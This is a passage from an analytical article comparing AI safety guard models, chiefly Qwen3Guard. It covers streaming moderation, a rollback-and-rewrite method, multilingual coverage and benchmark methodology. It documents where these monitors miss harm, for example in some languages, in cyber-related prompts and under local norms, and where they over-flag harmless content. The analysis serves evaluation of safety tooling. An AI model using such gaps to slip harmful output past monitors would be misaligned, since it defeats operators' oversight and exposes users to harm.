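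Repeated checking also changes accuracy. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both 8B models on responses as they grew and compared their verdicts sentence by sentence. The table shows the share of unsafe responses flagged within two sentences and the share of safe responses flagged at any point.

| Test set | Unsafe: Stream | Unsafe: Gen | Safe: Stream | Safe: Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
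| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 79.8% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% | 95.0% | 15.3% | 20.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 91.0% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 71.5% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| StreamSafe | 36.9% | 52.0% | 12.6% | 45.4% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen caught more harm early on every set, but it also raised more false alarms. The difference is largest on StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues' own test, which includes reasoning traces. There, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged almost half of the safe responses at some point. A model trained on complete responses may well misjudge unfinished reasoning, and repeated checks increase the chance of a mistake. Training on partial text seems to have given Qwen3Guard-Stream an advantage besides speed.

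### Accuracy compared with Qwen3Guard-Gen

On complete test sets, the streaming model is usually a little less accurate. These are the team's average F1 scores, with Qwen3Guard-Gen first and Qwen3Guard-Stream second:

| Tests | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 → 86.3 | 89.3 → 89.1 | 90.0 → 88.3 |
| English responses | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 → 80.5 | 84.6 → 84.1 | 85.1 → 84.4 |
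| Chinese responses | 84.9 → 81.9 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 87.1 → 85.0 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 → 64.4 | 81.6 → 80.2 | 85.0 → 82.7 |
| Multilingual responses | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The average loss is about two points, as the team says, but the 0.6B model loses ten on multilingual prompts. Its English score on those prompts rises from 90.2 to 91.1. The loss comes mainly from the 30 languages that the team groups as "Others", where the average falls from 72.2 to 61.5. The scores for individual languages and this group imply an overall average of 65.8 instead of the reported 64.4, so the true loss may be closer to nine points. Either way, the smallest streaming model is a poor choice for a service with users in many languages.

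The team attributes the lower accuracy partly to the streaming model's limited view of the text. That makes sense for responses, where a later sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. But it can't explain the lower accuracy on prompts, because the guard reads the whole prompt before grading it.

These averages also use whichever of strict and loose mode scores better on each test, so an operator who stays in loose mode can see a much larger drop. On PolST, the team's test of politically sensitive Chinese content, the 8B model's loose-mode score for responses falls from 85.3 with Qwen3Guard-Gen to 70.5 with the streaming model, while the strict-mode score barely changes. The streaming model evidently labels many of these responses controversial where Qwen3Guard-Gen labels them unsafe.

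*PGuard* provides a separate comparison of the two 8B models, both in strict mode:

| Measure | Gen | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, average F1 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Responses, average F1 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| Prompts on cyberattacks and dangerous science, average F1 | 73.8 | 63.1 |
| Harmless prompts flagged in over-refusal tests | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| Harmless responses flagged in over-refusal tests | 1.6% | 0.5% |
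| Ordinary prompts flagged | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary responses flagged | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Here the streaming model does better on prompts, mostly because it flags less on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, where strict mode tends to flag too much. It does worse on responses, largely because of one benchmark, S-Eval. Without S-Eval, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.9. The drop of almost 11 points on prompts about cyberattacks and dangerous science is more worrying, since missing one could have serious consequences. Overall, Qwen3Guard-Stream seems to be the more permissive of the two models, raising fewer false alarms but missing more harmful content.

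### Rewriting an answer instead of stopping it

Once the guard flags an answer, the simplest response is to cut it off, but this leaves the user with half an answer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, propose going back a short way and trying again. Their system keeps the newest tokens in a hidden buffer, so that the user always sees the text slightly late. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the system does the following:

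1. It deletes the tokens in the buffer and returns the chat model to its state before it wrote them.
2. It shows the model the user's request and the rejected text and asks for a brief self-criticism, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
3. It puts the self-criticism into the answer and lets the model continue from there.
4. It checks the new text and repeats the process if necessary, up to a fixed number of attempts.

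The Qwen team tested this method with Qwen3-4B as the chat model and the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream as the guard. The buffer held 40 tokens, and the system could make up to five attempts.

| | Non-thinking, before | Non-thinking, with CARE | Thinking, before | Thinking, with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 95.7% | 59.0% | 88.9% |
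| Quality score | 50.0 | 66.4 | 58.1 | 67.8 |
| Average wait, in tokens | – | 70.1 | – | 101.0 |

Without further training, the chat model became almost as safe in non-thinking mode as the version trained with the hybrid reward, which Qwen3-235B rated safe 86.5% of the time. In thinking mode, the trained version did much better than the untrained one, at 83.4%. A plausible reason is that the system can only take back text that is still in the buffer. When the guard needs more than 40 tokens to detect harm, as it often does with reasoning traces, some of the harmful text stays in the answer.

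The quality scores are harder to interpret. Another Qwen model assigned them, and the team doesn't say which prompts they cover. If most of the prompts were harmful, the judge may have scored answers higher for being safer, and the rise wouldn't show that CARE preserves the quality of answers to ordinary prompts.

The technical report describes the wait as extra tokens caused by rollbacks. Hu and colleagues, who defined the measure, also count the 40 tokens needed to fill the buffer at the start. By their definition, rollbacks added only about 30 tokens per answer in non-thinking mode and 61 in thinking mode, or roughly 0.75 and 1.5 rollbacks. At 40 tokens per second, the full waits would be 1.8 and 2.5 seconds.

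### Later streaming guards

Several groups have since tried to improve on Qwen3Guard-Stream, mostly by changing when the guard gives a verdict or what information it uses.

Yu and colleagues' SentGuard checks a response one sentence at a time, because a single token often means little by itself. A buffer hides each sentence until the guard has approved it, while the chat model writes the next one. A check takes 36 milliseconds on average, usually less time than the chat model needs to write another sentence. The total delay was therefore 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, compared with 576 if the chat model had to pause for every check. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged about 70%. It also flagged slightly fewer safe responses, 7.4% compared with 9.3%. These are good results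 for a 4B model, although one of the test sets came from the same project as SentGuard's training data.

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a guard that estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. They had four models continue each prefix four times, graded the continuations with Qwen3Guard-Gen and used the average grade as the training target. The Qwen team's labelling starts similarly, but its second model then removes prefixes that lead towards harm without yet containing it. StreamGuard keeps them, so it can react to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear.

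The 8B StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the 813 unsafe responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode missed 7.9%. Their false positive rates on harmless responses that look unsafe were about the same, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Prediction seems to help without causing many more false alarms. The comparison may favour StreamGuard a little, because it was trained directly on Qwen3Guard-Gen's grades and the test came from the Qwen team.

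*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on false alarms. A guard may flag the last word of "how to overdose" even if the text is about preventing overdoses. When the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a token, the paper's system predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the answer so far together with that continuation, and gives a second verdict. It blocks the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe.

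On GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but harmless questions, this reduced over-refusal from 28.4% to 7.2%. The larger 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream over-refused 11.4% of the time without the second check. Successful jailbreaks also fell from 17.2% to 12.5% after further training of the basic guard. The chat model keeps writing during the second check, so an operator would need a buffer to keep harmful text from appearing in the meantime.

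Those over-refusal rates are far higher than the 0.5% that *PGuard* reports for the 8B model on harmless responses. The test sets differ, and Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which responses were over-refusals, so their rates may include refusals by GPT-4o itself. Still, a gap this large is a good reason for operators to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

**Reading a model's internal states.** Fang and colleagues argue that a guard trained on complete responses doesn't need token labels because its hidden states already contain signals of harm at each token. Their system, NExT-Guard, uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a hidden state into many simpler features. It selects typically 32 features that are more active in unsafe text and flags a token when the weighted sum of those features passes a threshold.

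Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard averages an F1 score of 90.8 on prompts, 6.4 points above the best supervised streaming guard. But the scores they list for Qwen3Guard-Stream closely match its published loose-mode results, and two of their three prompt tests suit strict mode better. The 8B model's published strict-mode scores on those tests average 90.3, which cuts the lead to 0.5 points. *PGuard* reports much worse results for NExT-Guard, including false alarms on 44% of harmless responses in over-refusal tests. PGuard's developers had to choose NExT-Guard's thresholds themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

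Other systems read the internal states of the chat model itself. *Kelp* (2025) attaches a small module to an unchanged chat model and tracks how its internal states change over time. *PGuard* similarly combines hidden states from three layers of the chat model, using layer weights that vary from token to token. Two of its three versions also keep a running summary of earlier text. PGuard is trained on labels for short segments, which are easier to produce than token labels.

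PGuard's best version for a 9B chat model reached an average F1 score of 86.0 on responses, three points above Qwen3Guard-Stream. Among the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. But its versions for 8B and 9B chat models also flagged 4% to 7% of harmless responses in over-refusal tests, many more than Qwen3Guard-Stream did.

PGuard's main advantage is its low cost, since the chat model has already done most of the computation. Its developers found that running a second large model as a guard could raise serving costs to as much as 2.7 times those of the chat model alone. But PGuard must be trained anew for every chat model and needs access to that model's internal states, so it can't protect a model available only through another company's interface. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs only the text, which the operator can convert into Qwen3's tokens if a different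 chat model wrote it.

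## Language coverage

The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects. That could mean that the underlying Qwen3 model can read them, that the team trained the guard on labelled examples in them, or that someone has tested it in them. The published figures show training and testing in far fewer languages.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't list the 119 languages. The team credits the guard's results in languages with little training data to the Qwen3 base model, so 119 is most likely the number of languages the base model can process. That ability helps, since a guard trained to recognize bomb-making instructions in English can often recognize them in Portuguese too. But a model that can translate a sentence may still miss that it contains a local insult or breaks a local law.

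### Training data by language

Chinese makes up 26.6% of Qwen3Guard-Gen's 1.19 million training samples, English 21.9% and Korean 9.9%. Ten more languages make up between 2.5% and 5.4% each: Indonesian, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai. The team reports 5.64% for all other languages combined, but its separate figures for prompts and responses add up to 4.64%, and only the lower number brings the total to 100%.

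That leaves about 55,000 samples for all the languages outside the top 13 combined. Spread evenly over those 106 languages, they would come to about 520 each, compared with 317,000 for Chinese. The real distribution is probably less even. Multilingual safety data is scarce, so the team used Alibaba's Qwen-MT to translate its samples into 15 additional languages. If the originals were in Chinese and English, the 15 would include the 11 other languages named above and only four more. The guard may therefore have been trained on labelled examples in as few as 17 languages, although the source data sets could have added others.

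The team checked the translations by looking for output that mixed languages, having a language model judge the quality, and having people review random samples. It doesn't report how many translations failed. These checks can show that a translation kept the original's meaning, but it also kept the original's safety label, which may not fit where laws or customs differ.

### Scores by language

The team tested prompts in 40 languages with RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text, and responses in 17 languages with a test set from PolyGuard, another open multilingual guard model. At least nine languages appear in both, so the two tests cover at most 48 of Qwen3Guard's 119 languages, and the rest have no reported score. Only ten languages have their own scores, because the team averages the other tested languages into a group called "Others". The team also names a PolyGuard test set for prompts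 but reports no scores for it.

These are the F1 scores on RTP-LX prompts:

| Language | Llama Guard 3 8B | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.0 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 47.4 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Arabic | 46.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Spanish | 48.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| French | 49.4 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 68.9 |
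| Indonesian | 50.7 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Italian | 46.2 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| Japanese | 49.2 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Korean | 46.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Russian | 48.9 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| 30 others | 46.0 | 78.6 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by less than a point on average in the ten named languages, but by 5.3 points in the other 30. This is good evidence that its ability carries over to languages with little or no training data. The amount of training data is a poor guide to the results. Qwen3Guard trails PolyGuard slightly in Korean, the third-largest language in its training data, but leads by 3.5 points in Arabic, which had half as many samples.

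On responses, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B averages 77.6, compared with 74.0 for PolyGuard and 65.8 for Llama Guard 3. The Qwen model's scores vary little between languages, from 76.8 in Italian to 78.9 in English when each language uses its better mode. PolyGuard's developers built both their model and this test from WildGuard's data, so any bias in the test should favour PolyGuard.

### How much the prompt scores depend on strict mode

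Qwen3Guard's lead on prompts disappears in loose mode. Its average over the 40 languages falls from 85.0 to about 48.8, barely above Llama Guard 3's 46.6, and its Arabic score falls from 88.4 to 43.5. On responses, the two modes differ by at most two points in every named language.

The Arabic scores give a rough idea of how the model grades toxic prompts. If everything the guard flags is toxic, recall follows directly from F1 (both written as fractions):

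recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

For loose mode, this gives a recall of 0.435 / 1.565, or about 28%. Recall in strict mode is at least 79%, because any false alarms would mean a higher recall for the same F1. So the model apparently grades only about three in ten toxic Arabic prompts as unsafe, and about half or more as controversial. For English, the same calculation gives a recall of about 60% in loose mode.

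The type of text explains part of this. In *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) note that RTP-LX contains a lot of swearing and most of its prompts are fragments for a model to continue, rather than requests for help with something harmful. "Controversial" is a defensible grade for swearing. Because RTP-LX mainly tests whether a guard detects offensive language, a high score is weak evidence that the guard would catch a request for a weapon in the same language.

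But this doesn't explain why Arabic fares so much worse than English, since native speakers adapted most of the Arabic prompts from English ones. A lack of training data doesn't explain it either. Chinese has ten times as many training samples as Spanish, yet its score falls by 28 points in loose mode, compared with 11.5 for Spanish. The middle grade doesn't mean the same thing in every language, so an operator who chose loose mode after testing it in English could lose far more protection in Arabic or Japanese than expected.

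Loose mode sometimes scores higher than strict mode outside English. On another multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard*, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. In Arabic it scores 91.1 in loose mode and 80.8 in strict mode, whereas strict mode scores higher on RTP-LX.

### What translated tests leave out

PolyGuard's test data was machine-translated from English. According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, the model that translated the Arabic prompts refused some of them, which made the set milder than the original. They also report that GPT-4o, rather than a person, checked the quality. Much of Qwen3Guard's training data is machine-translated too, and a test made the same way will tend to have the same gaps. Qwen3Guard's similar scores across languages therefore partly show that it can judge the same American-style prompts in 17 languages.

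Prompts translated from English can miss local ways of speaking because they reflect what English speakers wrote. Arabic speakers, for example, may refer to mental illness or family honour indirectly, using phrases that would not appear in a translation from English.

Translated test sets can also miss local law. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test for Southeast Asia, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) describe how their annotators disagreed about criticism of Thailand's royal family. Insulting the family has legal consequences there. Criticism is legal, but some Thais consider it inappropriate. A test set translated from American English is unlikely to include such a case, and even less likely to label it correctly.

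Advice that suits one country can be inappropriate in its neighbour. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people in Myanmar bathe Buddha images at the start of Songkran, the new year festival, while people in Thailand do so at the end. Such differences also exist between places that share a language, as Chu and colleagues' work on Taiwanese prompts shows for Chinese.

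The Qwen team acknowledges that Qwen3Guard may not adequately account for regional laws, social norms or cultural sensitivities. It also warns that the streaming variant may make more mistakes in languages with few resources.

### Arabic: a judge that was also tested

Abdelnasser and colleagues collected 8,270 harmful prompts and produced six versions of each, one in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and five in regional varieties (Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan). They used Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B to judge several chat models' answers to these prompts, so most of their results describe the chat models. For example, of the answers from Karnak 1, an Arabic model, Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% in strict mode and 9.1% in loose mode.

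The researchers also tested the judge itself. Two people labelled 1,440 of the answers for safety, and a third settled their disagreements.

| | Accuracy | Unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% |
| Calling every answer safe | 57.6% | 0% |

This is the strongest outside evidence for Qwen3Guard in a language other than English or Chinese. The two annotators agreed on 85.8% of the answers before the third got involved, so the guard came about as close to the final labels as could reasonably be expected. The figures imply that it flagged about 18% of the safe answers. On answers to prompts about child sexual exploitation, false alarms lowered its accuracy to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.5% it would have scored by calling every answer safe.

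The sample may exaggerate both recall and false alarms because roughly half of it came from answers that at least one guard had flagged, leaving fewer cases that every guard missed or correctly passed. Qwen3Guard was much less reliable at recognizing refusals, with an accuracy of 72.6%, so Arabic refusal rates measured with it should be read with some caution.

The test can't show how well the guard handles dialects. The prompts came in six varieties of Arabic, but the chat models nearly always answered in Modern Standard Arabic, and only 22 of the 1,440 answers were in a regional variety. The researchers also didn't test how well Qwen3Guard classifies the dialect prompts, so an operator whose users write in Moroccan Arabic still has no direct measure of how well it classifies their prompts.

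### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard 8B in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The test started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, had written for an earlier project. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and for each policy other models wrote one conversation that followed it and one that broke it. The guard had to identify the violations.

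| F1 score | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard's score falls by a third when everything is in an African language, and by more than half when only the conversation is. But the test is a poor fit for a guard with a fixed policy. If half of the conversations broke a rule, as the design suggests, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67, which is higher than Qwen3Guard's score even in English. PolyGuard's steady scores are also below 67, so they aren't good evidence that it understands these languages better.

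The drop from English is still worrying, because the task was the same in every language. Part of the drop may come from the translations, which Abdullahi and colleagues made with Google Translate. They filtered the translations with an automatic quality score, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. It is also unclear which of the ten languages the Qwen team counts among its 119.

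### Southeast Asian languages and customs

Tasawong and colleagues' benchmark helps separate the effects of language and culture, because each item exists in both English and a regional language (Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai or Vietnamese). Native speakers corrected machine translations of general safety prompts and wrote new prompts about local topics. For a harder set, the researchers listed things people should not do in each country and generated requests for content encouraging those things.

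They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, so Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes don't affect it. Higher is better, up to 100. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B on prompts:

| Prompts | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Local topics, written by native speakers | 96.3 | 95.3 |
| Requests that break local norms | 55.0 | 45.9 |

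Scores fall by one to nine points when the language changes, but by about 40 when the test moves from general safety to local norms, even in English. Translating every message into English before checking it would therefore recover only a small part of the loss. The measure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because scores fall when harmful items are rarer, and the researchers counted the many borderline prompts in the hardest set as safe. But Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3 27B scored 65.3 on the same requests in the regional languages, so better results were possible. Llama Guard 3 did about as badly as Qwen3Guard, with 47.4.

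The same team then trained its own guard, SEA-Guard, on about 870,000 synthetic samples per language, which it generated around local topics instead of translating from English. On the team's new benchmark, the 8B version scored 59.0 on the hardest prompts in the regional languages, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard. On responses about the same norms, the two were almost equal, at 71.3 and 71.1. Testing on the team's own benchmark may have helped SEA-Guard, but the result suggests that local training data matters most for prompts, where the guard has no answer to help it detect the harm.

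## Benchmark scores against other open guard models

The Qwen team compared Qwen3Guard with other open guard models on seven sets of English prompts, seven sets of English responses and a smaller group of Chinese tests. The table gives average F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The first row shows Qwen3Guard's published averages, and the next two show averages of its individual scores with one mode used for every test.

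| Model | English prompts | English responses | Reasoning traces | Chinese prompts | Chinese responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, as published | 90.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose mode | 86.3 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 85.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 61.5 |
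| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 39.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 45.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 44.1 | 56.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.4 | 62.2 | 61.1 | 41.7 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 44.4 | 53.7 |

The reasoning traces are one of the seven English response tests, so they also count towards the average in the column before them.

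Qwen3Guard leads all five columns in the published figures. When limited to a single mode, it leads every column except English prompts.

### One guard with two scores

Qwen3Guard has two scores on each test, and its published average uses the higher one each time, while the other models have only one score per test. The technical report explains this below its tables but not in the caption of its opening chart.

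On English prompts, the 8B model's strict-mode average is:

(68.9 + 68.8 + 91.4 + 86.1 + 99.5 + 100.0 + 88.9) / 7 = 86.2

Qwen3Guard averages 86.3 in loose mode, and PolyGuard is slightly ahead of both modes at 87.0. Choosing the better mode for each test adds almost four points to Qwen3Guard's average and moves it from a close second to a clear first.

Under the same rule, an operator who could switch between PolyGuard and Nemotron and took the better score on each test would average 88.6, while neither guard averages above 87.0 alone. That would cut Qwen3Guard's lead from three points to 1.4.

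The rule makes little difference on English responses. Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best rival. Without the reasoning traces, Qwen3Guard still leads, but by less, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.3 in loose mode, compared with 81.4 for WildGuard.

Choosing the mode is reasonably defensible, because operators who install Qwen3Guard can also choose between the two modes, and those who know their local policy would pick the one that fits it. Scoring the model in a mode they would reject understates its usefulness. The published 90.0 can therefore be read as the result for operators who always choose correctly. Luck probably had little effect on that score, because the two modes differ by 12 to 15 points on the three tests where the choice matters most.

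But ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 can be adjusted too. Both provide a probability, so an operator could set a different threshold for each policy. The Qwen team reports one score per test for each of them, so its averages compare an adjusted Qwen3Guard with unadjusted rivals. The single-mode averages are the fairer basis for a ranking, though the published ones better show what an operator with a well-understood policy could get from Qwen3Guard.

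### Reasoning traces

At judging reasoning traces, Qwen3Guard in strict mode beats WildGuard by 12.6 points but PolyGuard by only 2.9, though the team says it significantly outperforms all earlier guards. The team also wrote the labels for this test, presumably following its own policy, which should give its model some advantage.

Newer guards have since matched Qwen3Guard. In the tests that Alibaba AAIG ran for *YuFeng-XGuard*, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 84.2 on the traces in strict mode, almost the same as before. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.1. The 0.6B version of YuFeng-XGuard scored 87.3, but its 8B version scored only 82.9. Differences of a few points on this test are therefore weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

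### Chinese scores without PolST

The Chinese averages come from three prompt tests and four response tests. All but one in each group are machine translations of English sets. The exception is PolST, the in-house test on politically sensitive topics, which has an outsized effect on the averages. On PolST prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B scores 88.6 in strict mode, while PolyGuard scores 48.3 and no other rival scores above 20.

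| Average F1 | Prompts, all tests | Prompts without PolST | Responses, all tests | Responses without PolST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode each time | 85.1 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 81.5 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 78.6 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| PolyGuard | 68.4 | 78.5 | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| WildGuard | 55.1 | 73.8 | 61.5 | 76.1 |
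| Nemotron | 39.1 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45.6 | 58.5 | 62.2 | 73.6 |

Qwen3Guard's published lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts is 16.7 points, but it falls to 4.9 without PolST. If Qwen3Guard also uses the same mode for every test, it leads by 3.3 points in loose mode and trails by half a point in strict mode. These small differences are weak evidence of which model is better, because they come from only two prompt tests, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest.

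Even with PolST excluded, Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard on Chinese responses by eight to nine points in either mode. Translation may help it a little, since the team used Alibaba's own translation model for both the tests and much of the training data, but a lead this large is unlikely to come from translation style alone.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) also leaves out PolST and lists the two modes separately. Its own 15-billion-parameter model averages 84.8 on the same two Chinese prompt tests, three points above Qwen3Guard's loose mode. The paper's prompt table also includes XSTest, but the XSTest scores match the ones the Qwen team published for responses, so the paper's overall averages for Chinese prompts are unreliable.

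### Why the benchmarks disagree

A guard's rank depends heavily on whose definition of harm the test uses. Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set show this most clearly:

| F1 score | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| PolyGuard | 90.3 | 74.1 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 |
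| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |

WildGuard scores 19 F1 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI's set. This is because WildGuard flags many prompts, which suits Aegis's strict labels but lowers its precision on OpenAI's more permissive set. If WildGuard caught every harmful prompt in OpenAI's set, its F1 score of 72.1 would mean that 44% of the prompts it flagged were labelled harmless.

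ShieldGemma has the opposite problem. If everything it flagged on Aegis were harmful, its score of 70.3 would mean it caught only 54% of the harmful prompts. It may be making much the same judgements on both sets but scoring higher on one because they match that set's labels better.

*CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on guards that adapt to new policies, describes the same problem across many safety benchmarks, which differ in what they count as harm, what they are meant to measure, and whether people labelled prompts alone or with their answers. The researchers checked a sample of labels against a single policy based on those of MLCommons and OpenAI, and had to reverse some.

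The choice of tests can therefore decide a close ranking. Without ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, Qwen3Guard in strict mode would lead PolyGuard on English prompts by 93.2 to 92.7. Without the two Aegis sets, loose mode would lead PolyGuard by 89.1 to 86.5. PolyGuard comes first on the full list because it does fairly well under both kinds of policy, while each of Qwen3Guard's modes suits only one.

Some tests barely distinguish the guards. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. Five of the seven rivals score at least 98 on it.

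### Comparisons by other groups

Alibaba AAIG has rerun many of these tests twice, in January 2026 for *YuFeng-XGuard* and in November 2026 for *PGuard*. The Qwen team is also part of Alibaba, but AAIG was promoting its own guards and had no reason to favor Qwen3Guard. The November comparison tested Qwen3Guard only in strict mode.

| Average F1 | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | PolyGuard | WildGuard |
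|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, Qwen team | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Prompts, January 2026 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Prompts, November 2026 | 81.4 | – | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| English responses, Qwen team | 83.6 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Responses, January 2026 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 72.8 | 76.6 |
| Responses, November 2026 | 86.6 | – | 76.9 | 81.6 |

The scores differ because the lists of tests differ, but the ranking is the same each time. PolyGuard is slightly ahead on prompts, and Qwen3Guard scores higher than both other models on responses.

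The size of the response lead is less certain. WildGuard scores only 43 in both reruns on S-Eval, the benchmark with links to Alibaba AAIG. Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard's strict-mode lead over WildGuard shrinks to 2.2 points in the January figures and 0.6 in the November ones. NVIDIA's newer 4B guard, which reasons before giving its verdict, averages 84.2 on responses in the January rerun, excluding S-Eval, nearly level with Qwen3Guard's 84.4 in strict mode.

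Scores from different papers can't safely be compared, even when the benchmark has the same name. On SafeRLHF responses, the Qwen team reports 70.5 for its 8B model in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. In the January rerun, the same modes score 90.9 and 93.7, so both results are much higher and loose mode scores higher than strict. WildGuard scores 64.2 in the Qwen team's results and 92.6 in the rerun. The two groups must have used different samples or labels.

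*PGuard* also reports how often the models flag ordinary traffic, which F1 scores can hide. WildGuard flagged about 3% of prompts and 0.9% of responses, less than half the rates for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. PolyGuard flagged more than either, at 7.8% of prompts and 5.8% of responses. An operator who cares most about not interrupting users might reasonably prefer WildGuard despite its lower F1 score.

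The broadest comparison, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, comes from outside Alibaba. It tested 35 guards on 44 data sets in 19 groups, using each developer's published instructions. YuFeng-XGuard 8B came first, and Qwen3Guard 8B came sixth, ahead of Nemotron, both Llama Guards, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. The only PolyGuard model tested, a small 0.5B version, also ranked below Qwen3Guard.

That ranking uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the 19 group scores and takes the 19th root, so one very low score can lower the result sharply. Qwen3Guard scored 0.108 on RTP-LX, the multilingual toxicity test, and 0.341 on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. With an ordinary average, it would score 0.790 and move from sixth to second among the seven guards whose group scores the paper lists, behind YuFeng-XGuard at 0.810. The geometric mean suits an operator who can't tolerate a serious weakness anywhere,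 but it understates Qwen3Guard's performance on typical tests.

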